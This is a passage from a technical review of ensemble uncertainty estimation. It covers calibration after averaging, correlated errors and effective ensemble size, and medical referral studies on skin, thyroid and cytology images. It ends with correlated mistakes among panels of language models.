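The same temperature also turns 20% into 6% and leaves 50% unchanged, which repairs the calibration completely. In Rahaman and Thiery's experiments, the best temperature for the averaged prediction was always below 1. Fitting the temperature requires cases that the members didn't train on, but not many, because it is a single number. With 50 held-out images, Rahaman and Thiery cut the ECE of the 30 mixup networks from 0.139 to 0.033.

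Good calibration depends on fitting the temperature to the combined prediction. Applying one temperature to all members before averaging worked about as well as scaling afterwards, provided it was chosen to give the best average, though the individual members were then slightly overconfident. Wu and Gales found smaller differences between scaling each member separately before averaging and scaling the average. On CIFAR-100, the ECE for an old, simple type of network was 0.032 with separate scaling and 0.022 with scaling afterwards. For three modern types the gap was 0.0025 or less, and one of them needed no recalibration.

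Statisticians also use the beta-transformed average, which was proposed by Gneiting and Ranjan and is described in *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011). It passes the average through the cumulative distribution function of a beta distribution, whose two parameters are estimated from past cases. If both parameters are 1, the average doesn't change, and if both are 3, an average of 80% becomes 94%. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) applies the method to weather forecasts and says it is less widely used than the plain average.

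### Counting the same evidence twice

When models use separate evidence, multiplying their odds, as in the calculation that gave 94%, is better than averaging and is the best rule. *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift* (Kumar, Ma and colleagues, 2022) proves that if two calibrated models are independent given the outcome, and all outcomes are equally common, no other way of combining their outputs makes fewer errors than adding their log-odds. For a yes-or-no question, that is the same as multiplying the odds.

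If both members use the same scan, the second adds nothing to the first, so the right figure is 80%, but multiplying their odds still gives 94%. The error grows with the number of members. If ten members each give 60% based on the same evidence, the product of their odds is $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, which is a probability of 98%.

Most ensembles lie between these extremes. Suppose each member's estimate misses the truth by an error with mean zero and variance $s^2$, and let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The sum of $M$ errors has a variance made up of $M$ terms of $s^2$ and $M(M-1)$ covariances of $\rho s^2$. Dividing by $M^2$ gives the variance of the mean error:

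$$\frac{Ms^2 + M(M-1)\rho s^2}{M^2} = s^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{M}\right)$$

If the errors were independent, it would be $s^2/M$. The effective number of members is the number of independent members that would give the same variance:

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1+(M-1)\rho}$$

Anyone who assumes independence gets a standard error that is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{M/M_{\text{eff}}}$.

| Correlation of errors | Effective number, 10 members | Standard error too small by | Effective number, 100 members | Standard error too small by |
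|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 9.5 |

If the members' errors have a correlation of $\rho = 0.5$, ten members count as about 1.8 independent ones, and even a million count as no more than two, because the effective number can't exceed $1/\rho$. Adding members barely changes the accuracy of the mean but steadily shrinks the naive standard error, which assumes independence, so a larger ensemble can be more overconfident than a small one.

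The effective number of members, $M_{\text{eff}}$, also corrects the combined odds. If each member alone gives odds of 4 to 1 (a probability of 80%), and the errors in the members' evidence are normally distributed and equally correlated, the combined odds should be $4^{M_{\text{eff}}}$ to 1. Two members with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.33 independent members, so their combined probability should be 86%.

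Estimating $s$ from the spread between the members makes the error larger. A shared mistake moves all the members by the same amount, which leaves their spread unchanged, so the expected variance between them is only $s^2(1-\rho)$. For ten members with a correlation of 0.5, a standard error calculated from the spread is too small by a factor of 3.3. Finding the shared part of the error requires past cases with known outcomes, because comparing the members with one another can't reveal it.

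Averaging still helps. The variance of the mean is never higher than a single member's, and averaging ten members with a correlation of 0.5 still removes 45% of it. Averaging probabilities doesn't assume independence either. Although Kumar and colleagues' proof favors adding log-odds, they found averaged probabilities somewhat more reliable on data unlike the training data. Overconfidence arises when someone multiplies the members' odds, divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{M}$, or treats nine agreeing models out of ten as nine independent confirmations. Rating agencies made a similar mistake with mortgage securities before 2008, when they underestimated how many loans would default together. Language models trained on overlapping text can share errors too.

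### Agreement without knowledge

The members of a combined model can agree completely about something none of them knows, because the errors they share don't show in the spread of their predictions. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case where this must happen. In a medical version, a network learns from many past drugs to predict how a child will respond, given a trial in adults. For half the drugs 90% of children respond and for the other half 10% do, and the adult results carry no information about which kind a drug is. The best prediction for a new drug is therefore 50%. Testing ten thousand more adults would leave it at 50%, but one child who responds would raise the figure for the next child to 82%.

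If the members represented this ignorance accurately, half would give 90% and half 10%, and their disagreement would be 0.53 bits, as in the two-member example in the first section. But training rewards each member for the best single prediction, so each learns to give 50%, and their disagreement is zero.

Young's theorem gives conditions under which this happens. The networks must be flexible enough to represent the best prediction, and that prediction must be the only one that minimizes the training loss. With enough training, every network must approach it from any random starting point. The measure of disagreement must be bounded, continuous, and zero when the members are identical. Disagreement then shrinks to zero for an ensemble of any size, while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In an experiment with eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 nats early in training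 to 0.00035 at the end (a nat is about 1.44 bits), while the true epistemic uncertainty was 0.368 nats throughout.

The theorem covers networks that learn from many data sets how to make predictions on a new one. A deep ensemble trained once on a single data set can behave quite differently. Young analyzes a simple version of such an ensemble, made of linear models with more parameters than data points. Training fixes the models' predictions only as far as the data determine them and leaves the rest at its random starting value. The models' disagreement on an unfamiliar input is therefore proportional to the variance of the starting weights, which the developer chooses. If the starting weights have twice the standard deviation that would match the real uncertainty about the true weights, the ensemble overstates the epistemic variance fourfold, and with half that standard deviation it understates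 the variance fourfold.

If developers draw an ensemble's starting weights from a distribution that reflects what they know beforehand, and keep training anchored to it, the spread of its predictions is right. The collapse in disagreement is also harmless for some decisions. A prediction of 50% for every new drug is calibrated, and a doctor who must treat a child now or not at all can't do better. It does harm when the doctor could test first. Zero disagreement suggests that no further information about the drug would make the outcome more predictable, when a single child's response would remove most of the uncertainty. It also misleads the developers, who need data from children rather than more data from adults.

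Disagreement can also vanish because of how people measure it. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divides a large number of networks into groups, averages within each group and compares the averages. As the groups grow, their averages approach the same value, so the disagreement between them goes to zero. Likewise, two random forests of 500 trees each, grown from the same patients, will give nearly the same predictions, and their agreement is almost no evidence that either is right. Kirsch confirmed the effect with 24 image networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers. As the groups grew, they disagreed less about the house numbers, and their disagreement became less useful for telling these unfamiliar images from familiar ones.

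Comparing individual networks rather than groups recovers the missing disagreement, because the total disagreement among all the networks equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may act as an ensemble internally, which would explain why wider networks disagree less. The evidence for this is weaker, and Kirsch grants that other explanations could fit. In a test on handwritten digits, disagreement fell as the networks grew wider but became slightly better at picking out images from outside the digit set, so a small disagreement can still rank cases correctly.

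Some network designs produce little disagreement when combined. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that make predictions about connected items, such as the atoms in a molecule or the sensors on a road system, using information from each item's neighbors. On a data set of traffic speeds, an ensemble of five such networks predicted the speeds better than a baseline that gave the same mean and spread everywhere, with a typical error of 13.6 against 16.4. But the ensemble was so overconfident that it did much worse on the negative log-likelihood, a score that heavily punishes confident mistakes (2.39 against 1.37, where lower is better). This was only slightly better than a single network's score of 2.51.

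That was the worst of eight data sets. On the others the ensemble generally beat the baseline, but its gains over a single network were small. In image recognition, ensembles typically assign the correct answer about 20% more probability than a single model does. Here the gain was below 1% for classification and usually about 5% for numerical predictions, with a maximum of 14%. To find the source of the gain, Vieira and colleagues combined the ensemble's averaged prediction with the predicted variance of one randomly chosen member. On two of the three numerical data sets this did about as well as the full ensemble, so the improvement came from better predictions and hardly at all from disagreement among the members.

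They also prove a bound that helps explain the agreement. All members fit the training items, so they agree there. If each member's predictions change little from one neighbor to the next, the members can't drift far apart in between. When the members fit the training data exactly,

$$\text{total variance between members} \le \frac{E - E_{\min}}{\lambda}$$

where $E$ is the expected amount by which a member's predictions vary between neighbors, $E_{\min}$ is the least variation that fits the training data, and $\lambda$ is small when some items have only weak links to the training items. The bound doesn't describe the training process, and it doesn't make good uncertainty estimates impossible. A Bayesian network of the same family, which samples its weights around one solution, scored 1.32 on the traffic data, just better than the constant baseline. A statistical method designed for smooth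 quantities on networks scored 0.98.

The number of members also limits how large the disagreement can be. Disagreement is defined as the information that an outcome carries about which member predicted it. Because there are only $M$ members to tell apart, that information can't exceed $\log M$, which is Aldomà and colleagues' cap. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the cap hardly matters, because disagreement can't exceed 1 bit anyway and two members are enough to reach it. For a choice among 100 diagnoses, total uncertainty can reach 6.6 bits, but five members can contribute at most 2.3 bits of disagreement, so strange and very strange cases may look alike.

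### Changed inputs and changed relations

Distribution shift can change the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes, and the two call for different safeguards. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the inputs change because the images look different, but the same tumors are malignant. If it adopts a better treatment, the relation changes because patients with the same readings die less often. A recession can also change the relation in lending, as borrowers with unchanged incomes and debts default more often.

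How much the members of a combined model disagree on a case depends only on the case's inputs and on the trained members. If the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs don't, each member gives the same probability as before, so their disagreement stays the same however wrong they have become. Adding more members, or more varied ones, would not make the disagreement reflect the change.

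In practice a changed relation often alters some inputs as well, so disagreement might still rise. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, tested this on a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block. Three networks, trained from different starting points, predicted what the robot's camera would record next. The researchers changed the simulation partway through and compared each run with an identical one without the change. On a slippery floor, the error in the block's predicted position grew to 2.79 times its normal size, while disagreement fell to 0.77 times its normal level. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of these runs, less than its false-alarm rate of 5%. A change in lighting, which did not affect how the block moved, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

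The networks' inputs included the last three camera frames, which held the information they needed. But their predictions depended little on how the block had responded to earlier pushes, which is where a change in friction shows up. Khan and Šiljak conclude that a more diverse ensemble wouldn't solve the problem. Their experiment was limited to one simulated task and three members with much less training than the original model, though they repeated the key test of which information the predictor fails to use on the original. They also found that disagreement was useful under familiar conditions, where it ranked one-step predictions by their actual error with a correlation of 0.56. Over long imagined sequences, the ranking fell to near chance.

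A simpler signal did detect the slippery floor. The gap between the prediction and the next observed frame roughly doubled. Comparing predictions with outcomes can reveal a changed relation because the outcomes reflect the change, but it requires waiting for those outcomes. A robot can observe the result of a push almost at once and a fund has last month's returns, while a lender may wait years to learn which borrowers default.

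Changed inputs are the easier case for ensembles, though sometimes total uncertainty flags them rather than disagreement among the members. In Aldomà and colleagues' experiment, the unfamiliar house numbers tended to have high total uncertainty, but so did many difficult ordinary photographs, and a rule that referred the most uncertain images to a person would have sent both kinds. Calibrating after combining also still worked under a mild change of inputs in Rahaman and Thiery's work, which trained networks with mixup on 1,000 clean images and tested them on noisy ones. Single networks had an ECE of 0.066, their plain average 0.151, and the average with a fitted temperature 0.017.

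Ensembles can also keep their accuracy under shift if their members rely on different features. Kumar and colleagues paired a standard model with one trained to ignore features that might not hold elsewhere, calibrated both on familiar data, and averaged their predictions. Over 11 naturally occurring shifts, the pair classified 74.5% of the shifted cases correctly, compared with 65.2% for the standard model and 72.3% for the robust one. The pair was also more accurate than either model on familiar data.

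Adding the log-odds of a standard model and a robust model works for some shifts and not for others. Suppose the standard model relies on a marking that one hospital puts on the scans of its sicker patients. At a hospital that uses no markings, the standard model has no basis for a prediction and gives 50%. Its log-odds are zero, so adding them leaves the robust model's answer unchanged. If a third hospital puts the same marking on its healthier patients, the standard model gives 20% where it should give 80%, which exactly cancels a correct 80% from the robust model. In three artificial data sets with reversed relations of this kind, the ensemble's accuracy fell between those of its two members. Calibration on the first hospital's patients can't reveal the problem, because the marking does predict illness there.

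## Tests on medical data sets

Most medical evidence on ensembles comes from retrospective tests. Researchers take images or records with known diagnoses, train the ensemble's models on some of them, and compare the combined predictions with the diagnoses for the rest. To study referral, they set aside the most uncertain test cases and count the errors among those that remain. The lower error count helps patients only if whoever receives the referred cases diagnoses them correctly, which these tests don't measure because no doctor examines those cases.

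The usual summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). It is the error rate on the answered cases, averaged as the share of cases answered rises from almost none to all, and lower is better. A system that errs on 10% of cases has an AURC of 0.10 if its errors are spread evenly over its confidence range, and about 0.005 if they all lie in its least confident tenth.

### Referral of skin lesions

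Koole, Guo and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) ran such a test on pictures of skin lesions in *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods*. They pooled about 92,000 images from 18 sources in a public archive, kept 5,920 for testing, and trained every method with the same network design to tell malignant lesions from others. About 30% of the lesions were malignant.

The deep ensemble averaged the predictions of five separately trained networks. The four rival methods estimate uncertainty with less computation, using one network. Monte Carlo dropout and DropConnect switch off random parts of the network on each of five passes and compare the answers. Flipout draws the network's weights from learned distributions. DUQ measures, in a single pass, how far an image lies from the typical image of each class.

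| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 91.1% | 0.035 | 0.016 |
| Deep ensemble | 92.6% | 0.013 | 0.012 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 92.7% | 0.043 | 0.014 |
| DropConnect | 92.7% | 0.057 | 0.014 |
| DUQ | 90.9% | 0.033 | 0.017 |
| Flipout | 86.8% | 0.020 | 0.034 |

The ensemble had by far the best calibration. Flipout came second on ECE despite having the worst accuracy and the worst AURC.

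When Koole and colleagues set aside the 20% of images on which the ensemble was most uncertain, its error rate fell from 7.4% on the whole test set to 2.5% on the remaining images. The 1,184 images set aside included about 320 of the ensemble's roughly 440 errors, so a dermatologist who received them would find the ensemble wrong on more than one in four.

A single network would probably have given much of the same benefit. A randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 88.9% of the time for the ensemble and 88.1% for the single network. All five uncertainty methods also tended to give high uncertainty to the same images. The rank correlation between their uncertainty scores ranged from 0.54 to 0.91 and was highest between the ensemble and DUQ, which needs only one pass through one network.

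For each method, the researchers counted how many of the other four got an image wrong. Average uncertainty rose with this count up to three, but fell on images that all four got wrong, where overconfidence peaked. A hospital that refers only uncertain cases would therefore miss the mistakes that nearly every method makes, and no choice of threshold would fix that. These shared errors are unsurprising because all the methods learned from the same images and used the same network design.

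The researchers noticed one possible cause but didn't measure its effect. Almost all the lesions that the models confidently classed as harmless carried a marker that a clinician had placed to measure them. The models may have learned to associate the marker with harmless lesions, even though clinicians place it on lesions they think are worth measuring.

The uncertainty estimates worked better on cases that people also find ambiguous. The archive contains 3,289 lesions that its contributors could not label as benign or malignant, and the researchers kept these out of training. The ensemble's average entropy was 0.39 on these lesions and 0.16 on the ordinary test images.

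### Thyroid nodules on a second data set

The skin test images came from the same pool as the training images, so the results are weak evidence of performance at a clinic with different equipment. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, tested a finished system on a second data set without adjusting the system. It uses an ultrasound image of a lump in the thyroid gland to advise on whether to do a needle biopsy. Five networks each estimate the probability of cancer, and the system recalibrates each estimate and averages them. If the networks' disagreement exceeds a limit, the system refers the image to a radiologist. Otherwise, it advises against biopsy when the average is low, advises biopsy when it is high, and refers the image when it is in between.

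The researchers chose the cutoffs on separate images. They aimed for at least 98% of the nodules with advice against biopsy to be benign, and at least 95% of those with advice for biopsy to be malignant.

The ECE was 0.014 on the development collection of 5,000 images, where networks were tested only on images they had not trained on, and 0.190 on the second collection of 614 images. The Brier score on the second collection was 0.228, only slightly better than the 0.237 a model would score by predicting the overall cancer rate of 38% for every image. The AUROC fell from 0.94 to 0.79.

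With a disagreement limit that 80% of development images would pass, the system referred 31% of images in the first data set and 63% in the second. It referred 84% of the second data set under a stricter limit that only half of the development images would pass, so the rise from 31% to 84% partly reflects the stricter limit.

Part of the remaining rise in referrals came from the smaller share of malignant images in the second data set. In the development data, 71% of the images were malignant, and the system referred 20% of those and 60% of the benign ones. In the second data set, only 38% were malignant. If the system had referred the same share of each kind as before, it would have referred 44% of all the images. The table compares this figure with the actual referral rate.

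| | Development data | Same behavior, new case mix | Second data set, same setting | Second data set, stricter setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advised against biopsy | 9% | 19% | 1% | 1% |
| Advised biopsy | 60% | 37% | 36% | 15% |
| Referred | 31% | 44% | 63% | 84% |
| Malignant among those advised biopsy | 95% | 83% | 62% | 77% |

The largest change is in the top row, where the system should have spared about 19% of the patients both a biopsy and a review but spared 1%.

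The system advised against biopsy for none of the 236 malignant nodules in the second data set, compared with 14 of 3,574 in the development data. This is weak evidence of safety, because the system gave that advice for only six images in the second data set. Six images drawn at random would all have been benign about one time in twenty, and finding no cancer among six is statistically compatible with a true cancer rate of up to 39%.

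The mass referral can be seen as a safeguard at work, because the networks disagreed more on the unfamiliar images, as an ensemble should. Only 21% of these images passed the stricter limit, compared with half of the development images. An ordinary classifier would have given advice on all 614, with badly wrong probabilities. But sending everyone to a radiologist would also miss no cancers, and it needs no networks. The safeguard also let many errors through. At the same setting as before, 83 of the 221 nodules for which the system advised biopsy were benign, more than a third, although the researchers had allowed for one in twenty. On these images the networks agreed with one another and were too confident.

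The system therefore failed to save labor and only partly worked as a safeguard. The jump in referrals would still be useful to a hospital as an alarm, because it appears within days, before the confirmed diagnoses needed to calculate ECE are available.

The hospital could then recalibrate the system on its own patients, as Sadib and colleagues recommend. Some of the error probably comes from the difference in case mix, because a model calibrated where 71% of nodules are malignant will overstate the risk where 38% are. Recalibration would correct that part, but it would barely improve how the system ranks nodules by risk. The fall in AUROC means the system had become worse at telling malignant nodules from benign ones.

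The cutoffs would need a larger sample too. The researchers set them five times, using 400 images each time, and the probability below which the system advised against biopsy ranged from 1% to 38%.

### Referring by the average or by disagreement

An ensemble can refer the cases where its average probability is closest to the cutoff or those where its members disagree most. Sadib and colleagues built their system around disagreement, measured by mutual information, but also tested two alternatives on the development data. The AURC was 0.045 for mutual information, 0.036 for the variance of the members' probabilities, and 0.031 for the confidence of the average. All three rules referred between 30% and 32% of the images. The system advised against biopsy for 14 malignant nodules with mutual information, about 8 with variance, and about 5 with the confidence of the average.

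In *Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI*, Tan, Jin and colleagues (2020) found a smaller difference in the same direction. They studied screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. In their scheme, a doctor reviews every image that the ensemble classifies as diseased, but patients it classifies as healthy go home, so nobody would notice a missed case. They proposed that the doctor also review the 5% of "healthy" images with the highest uncertainty.

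With an ensemble of ten networks, having a doctor review the 5% of images selected by the average prediction cut the number of missed patients by 29%, from about 2,700 to 1,918. Selecting the images by variance cut it by 26%, to 1,997, and reviewing a random 5% would have cut it by about 5%. Reviewing every image that either rule selected added little, so the two rules seem to find mostly the same patients. The calculation assumes that the doctor judges every reviewed image correctly.

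Tan and colleagues explain the result with a model in which the members' probabilities for a patient follow a beta distribution with mean $\mu$. They assume that its two parameters add up to the same constant $c$ for every patient. The variance is then

$$\frac{\mu(1-\mu)}{1+c}$$

which depends on nothing but the mean. For patients classified as healthy, with $\mu$ below 50%, a higher mean always brings a higher variance. With infinitely many members the two rules would therefore rank these patients identically. With ten members, the measured variance tends to be a noisier guide to the same ranking.

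The assumption also rules out pairs like Anna and David in the earlier example, who had the same average risk although the members agreed about her and disagreed about him. Counting errors also favors the average, because the average of a calibrated ensemble determines the probability that its answer is wrong, and disagreement can't improve that estimate. Disagreement is useful when a specialist or another test can settle which members are right, but none of these studies measured how often that was possible.

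In *DEGRE*, Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues tried to learn the referral rule from data. They trained a small network to predict whether the ensemble's answer was wrong from two features of its output, using cases the ensemble had not seen in training. They referred the cases with the highest predicted chance of error. Over twelve sets of medical scans, they report an AURC on average 68.2% lower than that of the same ensemble with a plain confidence threshold.

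There are reasons to discount that figure. The two features are the confidence of the averaged prediction and what the researchers call disagreement. But their formula for disagreement gives the entropy of the averaged prediction, which does not measure how the members differ. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, this entropy can be calculated from the confidence, so it adds no information.

The same percentage reduction can also describe gains of very different sizes. With five members, the AURC for brain tumors fell by a third, but only from 0.0003 to 0.0002. The largest gains come from small test sets. For bleeding on head CT scans, the AURC fell from 0.033 to 0.009, but the reported rates fit a test set of only about 30 images. The learned rule answered 28 of them and the plain threshold answered 25, with two errors each. On a second collection of CT scans with bleeding, about 320 images, the AURC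 fell from 0.022 to 0.004. But at the thresholds the researchers chose, the error rate on the answered cases fell only from 5.2% to 4.6%, and the learned rule referred more cases. A rule that learns from an ensemble's mistakes also needs many examples, and an accurate ensemble makes few mistakes.

### Ensembles against one recalibrated model

A single network with recalibrated probabilities might do as well as these ensembles with a fifth of the training. Koole and colleagues didn't test this in the skin study, because they compared their ensemble with a single network without recalibrating it. Recalibration might have removed much of that network's ECE of 0.035.

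The thyroid study made a fair comparison on its development data by recalibrating both the ensemble and each of its members, and their calibration was nearly equal. The ensemble had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.0138, the members averaged 0.0152, and the 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Recalibration made a much larger difference than the number of networks, since the ensemble's ECE was 0.0288 without it.

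The ensemble was still slightly better at choosing which cases to refer. When both systems referred cases based on confidence, the ensemble advised against biopsy for 0.14% of malignant nodules and the single networks for 0.26%, a difference of about one cancer in a thousand. Their referral rates were nearly the same, at 32% to 33%.

Albzour and Lam (2026), in *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification*, found a sharper contrast between the two qualities. They trained two networks to separate normal from abnormal cells on Herlev, a collection of 917 cervical screening images. They recalibrated each network, averaged the two, and compared the result with the better network on its own.

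| | ECE, one model | ECE, ensemble | AURC, one model | AURC, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid nodules | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.0324 | 0.0310 |
| Pap smears (Herlev) | 0.025 | 0.034 | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |

On the Pap smears, the ensemble halved the AURC and did better in all five rounds of testing. Its calibration was worse, as expected after averaging calibrated members. Recalibrating the average, which the researchers didn't do, would probably have fixed the ECE without affecting referral.

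Albzour and Lam also report that the ensemble made no errors on the 73% of images it was most confident about, compared with 18% for the single network. The gap is less impressive than it looks because this measure stops at the first mistake, so one error at about the 168th image in order of confidence determined the single network's figure.

The kind of error matters as well. Without referral, the ensemble made 25 errors and the single network 31, but the ensemble missed 14 abnormal cells and the single network 10. If a missed abnormality is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio used in the earlier examples, the weighted error total is 14 × 9 + 11 = 137 for the ensemble and 10 × 9 + 21 = 111 for the single network. The single network is the better choice whenever a miss is more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. A lower cutoff might change this, but AURC can't be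 used to check because it counts both kinds of error equally.

Results on other cell images are mixed. In *Reliability-Aware Hybrid-K Ensemble Selection for Cervical Cytology Classification* (2026), Albzour and Lam compared nine networks on a collection with five cell types and chose the same pair. The ensemble's AURC was 43% lower than that of the best single network. Calibration also improved, with an ECE 36% lower for the worst-calibrated cell type. None of the gains was statistically significant, and the researchers did not calibrate on fully independent images. In their Herlev paper, they also summarize a third study, on cells prepared in liquid. Recalibration there cut the ECE of every model and every size of ensemble by 85% to 95%, after which ensembles brought no consistent benefit.

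Recalibration also accounted for much of the improvement in Mehmood, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), *High performance white blood cell classification using ensemble CNNs*, where it reduced the ECE of an ensemble of three small networks from 0.023 to 0.008. The ensemble was underconfident before recalibration, and its accuracy of about 99% only matched that of its best member.

Some comparisons in this literature cannot support the conclusions researchers draw from them. Laksara and Thayasivam (2025), in *Enhancing Multi-Label Thoracic Disease Diagnosis with Deep Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification*, trained nine networks to find 14 conditions on chest X-rays. They first tried Monte Carlo dropout but abandoned it because its ECE was 0.759, compared with 0.073 for the ensemble. But they also reported a Brier score of 0.063 for dropout, and the two dropout figures can't both be right.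 ECE, the average gap between predicted probability and observed frequency, can't exceed the square root of the Brier score, which here is about 0.25. Comparing a model's confidence in "no disease" with the frequency of disease could produce an ECE that high.

The X-ray ensemble's calibration is also worse than its ECE suggests. The ECE for pneumonia was 0.071, but only a little over 1% of the X-rays in this collection show pneumonia. Because a probability can't fall below zero, almost all of that error must be overestimation, and the average predicted risk must be several times the true one. Laksara and Thayasivam give no ECE for a single network. They report an AUROC of 0.856 for the ensemble and 0.851 for its best member, but they chose the members partly by their scores on the test images, which inflates the result.

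On present evidence, the objection is mostly right about calibration, because one recalibrated network comes close to an ensemble and sometimes beats an ensemble that was not recalibrated after averaging. The objection is less convincing about referral, where the ensemble had the lower AURC in both direct comparisons above. These gains are modest compared with those in Rahaman and Thiery's experiment on ordinary photographs. A likely reason is that medical data sets are small, so researchers start from networks already trained on everyday pictures. All five thyroid networks began with the same weights, which probably made them more alike.

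A single network also can't show how far its answer depends on chance. In 2020, Dusenberry and colleagues trained many networks on intensive care records to predict death in hospital. The networks scored almost equally well on accuracy, ranking and calibration over the whole population, but for some patients their risk estimates differed enough to lead to different decisions. Recalibrating one of the networks would not have revealed this disagreement.

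The extra computation of running an ensemble is a weaker reason to choose a single network than it may seem. The five thyroid networks together took 45 milliseconds per image on one ordinary graphics processor. Most of the effort goes into training, and into checking and recalibrating the system at every site, which a single network also needs.

### Case mix, patients and subgroups

Most public medical data sets have a much higher share of diseased cases than a clinic would see. In the thyroid development data, 71% of the images were malignant, and in Herlev, 74% of the cells were abnormal, whereas most smears in a screening program are normal. Sadib and colleagues calculated how their system would perform at other cancer rates if it handled benign and malignant images as it did in the test. At a rate of 5%, only 29% of the nodules it advised for biopsy would be malignant, instead of 95%.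 By the same calculation, it would refer about 58% of images, nearly twice the 31% in the test, because it refers benign images much more often than malignant ones. A hospital with that cancer rate would be short of staff if it planned its radiologists' hours from the published figure.

Decision curves also depend on the case mix. *Early-fusion hybrid CNN-transformer models for multiclass ovarian tumor ultrasound classification* (Garcia-Atutxa, Martínez-Más and colleagues, 2025) reports a net benefit for a recalibrated system at risk thresholds between 5% and 20%. All 1,469 images came from one hospital in Beijing. A clinic with fewer tumors would have a different curve, even if the model's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

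Doctors have often filtered the cases before the model sees them. In the skin study, the best predictor of a model's uncertainty was how the diagnosis had been confirmed. Uncertainty was higher when it had been confirmed by laboratory examination of tissue, which is done only if a clinician finds a lesion suspicious. Of the lesions examined this way, 56% were malignant. The images that an ensemble refers may therefore be largely those that already worried a doctor. Koole and colleagues had no clinician look at the referred images, so their test can't show whether referral would add anything to a dermatologist's own judgment.

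Counting images can also overstate the amount of evidence. Mehmood and colleagues tested on 3,205 blood cell images from only 16 patients, about 200 each. Cells from one patient share the same stain, the same microscope and often the same disease, so errors on them are likely to be correlated. If that correlation were just 0.1, the 3,205 images would be equivalent to about 150 independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of members applied to images. The thyroid collection has no patient identifiers, so Sadib and colleagues could rule out duplicate images but not different images of the same patient in both training and test data.

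Labels cause a related problem. Software extracted the chest X-ray labels from radiologists' reports, and about 90% of the labels are correct. Laksara and Thayasivam found that disagreement among the ensemble's nine networks made up only 0.024 of the total uncertainty of 0.331. They concluded that noise in the data now limits accuracy more than the models do. But all nine networks were trained on the same labels, so they would also agree on any systematic mistake in them. The low disagreement fits either explanation, and testing the networks on labels from the same software can't show which is right.

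Some groups of patients barely appear in the data. The skin archive records skin type for only about 15% of its images, and most of those show light skin. Koole and colleagues included at least 100 test images of each of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from the lightest skin to the darkest. Even so, the test set had practically no malignant lesions on the darkest type, and only three to six on the next two. With six cancers, one miss lowers the measured detection rate by 17 percentage points, and detecting all six is compatible with a true detection rate of about 60%.

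The models were less uncertain about lesions on darker skin. The researchers attribute this to the near absence of cancers among those images, so the lower uncertainty may not reflect better performance. If a clinic adopted the referral rule as it stands, it would probably send a smaller share of its dark-skinned patients to a dermatologist. These patients may need the second opinion more, because earlier studies that Koole and colleagues cite found that skin models are less accurate on dark skin.

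## Tests on panels of language models

The networks in the skin and thyroid tests learned from the same images and often failed on the same cases. Language models from different companies seem more independent, since each company trains its own. Anyone can ask several of them the same question and take the most common answer. The share of models that gave that answer is then the confidence score. A cheaper method, called self-consistency, is to ask one model the same question several times. Its answers vary because a language model picks its words partly at random.

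Voting would work very well if the members erred independently. Suppose five models answer a yes-or-no question and each is right 80% of the time. The probability that at least three are right is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 = 94\%$$

A unanimous panel would be right 99.9% of the time, a 4–1 majority 98.5% and a 3–2 majority 80%. The vote share would understate the panel's reliability, because a 4–1 majority is only 80% of the members but its answer would almost certainly be right.

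### How often models make the same mistake

Two good models agree on most questions because both are right, so overall agreement is a poor measure of shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer on questions that both get wrong. Among 71 models on a leaderboard of four-option general-knowledge questions, the average was 60%, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. Among 349 models on a second leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

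Models from the same developer chose the same wrong answer more often, by about 2 points on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. Accuracy had a larger effect on the first leaderboard, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average chose the same wrong answer about 13 points more often than two average models. A plausible reason is that a good model's remaining errors are mostly on questions with a very convincing wrong option or a faulty answer key, which other good models also get wrong.

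Accurate models can still make fewer joint mistakes in total, simply because they make fewer mistakes. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for two models that judge whether claims are true. If they accept a false claim with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both accept it with probability

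$$p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each accept 15% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept 6.8% of false claims. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 5.6%, while halving the error rates instead reduces it to 3.1%. Gorbett and colleagues measured these two correlations for pairs from the same family of models and pairs from different families, using simple classifiers that read each model's internal activations. In their data, pairing across families cut joint acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another type of classifier joint acceptance rose slightly. Choosing accurate models helped more than choosing models from different makers.

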